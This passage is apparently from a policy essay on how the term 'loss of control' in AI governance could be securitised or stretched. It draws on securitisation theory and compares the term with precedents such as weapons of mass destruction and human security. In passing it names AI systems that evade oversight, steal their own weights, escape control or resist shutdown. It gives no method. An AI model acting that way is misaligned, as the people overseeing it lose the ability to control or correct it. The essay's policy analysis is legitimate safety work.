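Calling something a security threat can change how governments treat it, even when nobody changes what a term means. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation. Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state, and asks for measures that the normal rules wouldn't allow. The issue becomes a security matter only if the audience accepts this; otherwise, the declaration is just an attempt at securitisation. Newman quotes their description of the result as "justifying actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure".

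The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since a government may securitise an imaginary danger or fail to securitise a real one. Newman sees a case for deliberately securitising neglected problems, because it can bring them attention and resources, but he also warns that it can harm civil liberties and other public goods. *Against security*, a critique of security language, observes that claiming "security status" for an issue makes it seem more urgent than calling it a problem would.

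In 2023, Daniel Mügge argued that the EU had increasingly come to treat its regulation of digital technology as a security matter. A rule can gain a security justification while its definitions stay the same. Similarly, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute without any change in what officials meant by "loss of control".

Securitisation and concept creep can therefore occur separately, and each may be fairly harmless alone. The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control broadly but mostly requires risk assessment and paperwork. Gruetzemacher's emergency plan allows governments to shut down the power grid but defines loss of control narrowly. A law that combined the Code's definition with the plan's powers would be much more dangerous. Officials might use it against a foreign company's product that they already wanted to ban, though probably not against an unreliable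 chatbot. The fentanyl order similarly attached a powerful label to a problem the government was already fighting.

### How far the comparison holds

Before Congress passed its broad definition in 1994, "weapons of mass destruction" had an obvious central case in the bombing of Hiroshima, and governments had built treaties and inspectorates to prevent another such attack. Anyone who read about the Boston charge could see that a home-made bomb was far from that case. "National security" likewise had armies and defence ministries behind it, although Wolfers's complaint suggests that the term's meaning was always less settled than those institutions.

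When official definitions of "loss of control" in AI began to diverge, there was no confirmed case, and experts still disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was one. An official who first reads the phrase in a story about a deleted database has no undisputed case like Hiroshima to compare it with. No treaty deals specifically with AI systems that escape human control, and even Britain's AI Security Institute divides its time between that problem and misuse.

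The nuclear case is the most reassuring, but it is hard to apply to AI. Nuclear policy could survive a loose phrase because inspectors and treaties didn't depend on it. Efforts to prevent AI from escaping have much less support of that kind if "loss of control" becomes too vague to be useful. Some documents do describe specific behaviour, such as the Seoul statement's list of ways to evade oversight and the EU Code's rule on models that steal their own weights. Broader uses of "loss of control" matter less as laws name more of this behaviour directly.

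Human security is a closer match in this respect. The UN promoted the phrase before anyone had agreed on its central case, and governments adopted it quickly. What happened at the Trust Fund could easily happen in AI research, because it requires only a funder and a loosely defined term. If a government offered £50 million for work on loss of control and defined the term as any failure to direct a system reliably, a team already working on chatbot errors could apply by rewriting the first paragraph of its proposal. Its research may be excellent, but the grant would fund little or no extra work on systems that resist shutdown.

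The relabelling would do more harm with AI than it did with human security. Hunger and malaria had their own agencies and budgets, so a poor definition of human security didn't affect most of the work on them. Work on misaligned AI has far fewer other sources of funding.

Governments and companies could all endorse human control over AI while leaving out any duty that would inconvenience them, much as UN members endorsed human security in the 2012 resolution without mentioning torture. But this warning about consensus only partly fits the AI summits. UN members kept the phrase "human security" and weakened what it required, whereas governments stopped mentioning the evasion of oversight in their joint summit declarations after Seoul, an omission that is at least easy to notice.

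Mary Martin and Taylor Owen suggested limiting human security to threats that are severe enough, whatever their cause, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people, since both hunger and violence can kill. Applying the same limit to loss of control would make matters worse, because the cause is part of the term's meaning. A limit based on severity alone would include a terrorist who kills thousands with the help of a model that follows instructions and, like Apollo's cost threshold, exclude a model's escape that does no harm.

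The lack of settled institutions at least means there is less to undo. American agencies have used their own definitions of weapons of mass destruction for years, and replacing all 20 would mean changing laws and procedures across the government. Only a few laws mention loss of control in AI so far. A legal definition can also last once governments agree on it. The UN's 1948 convention defines genocide by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and international courts still apply that definition even though people often use the word more loosely. But governments wrote the convention just after the Holocaust, whereas anyone defining loss of control today has to imagine the worst cases.
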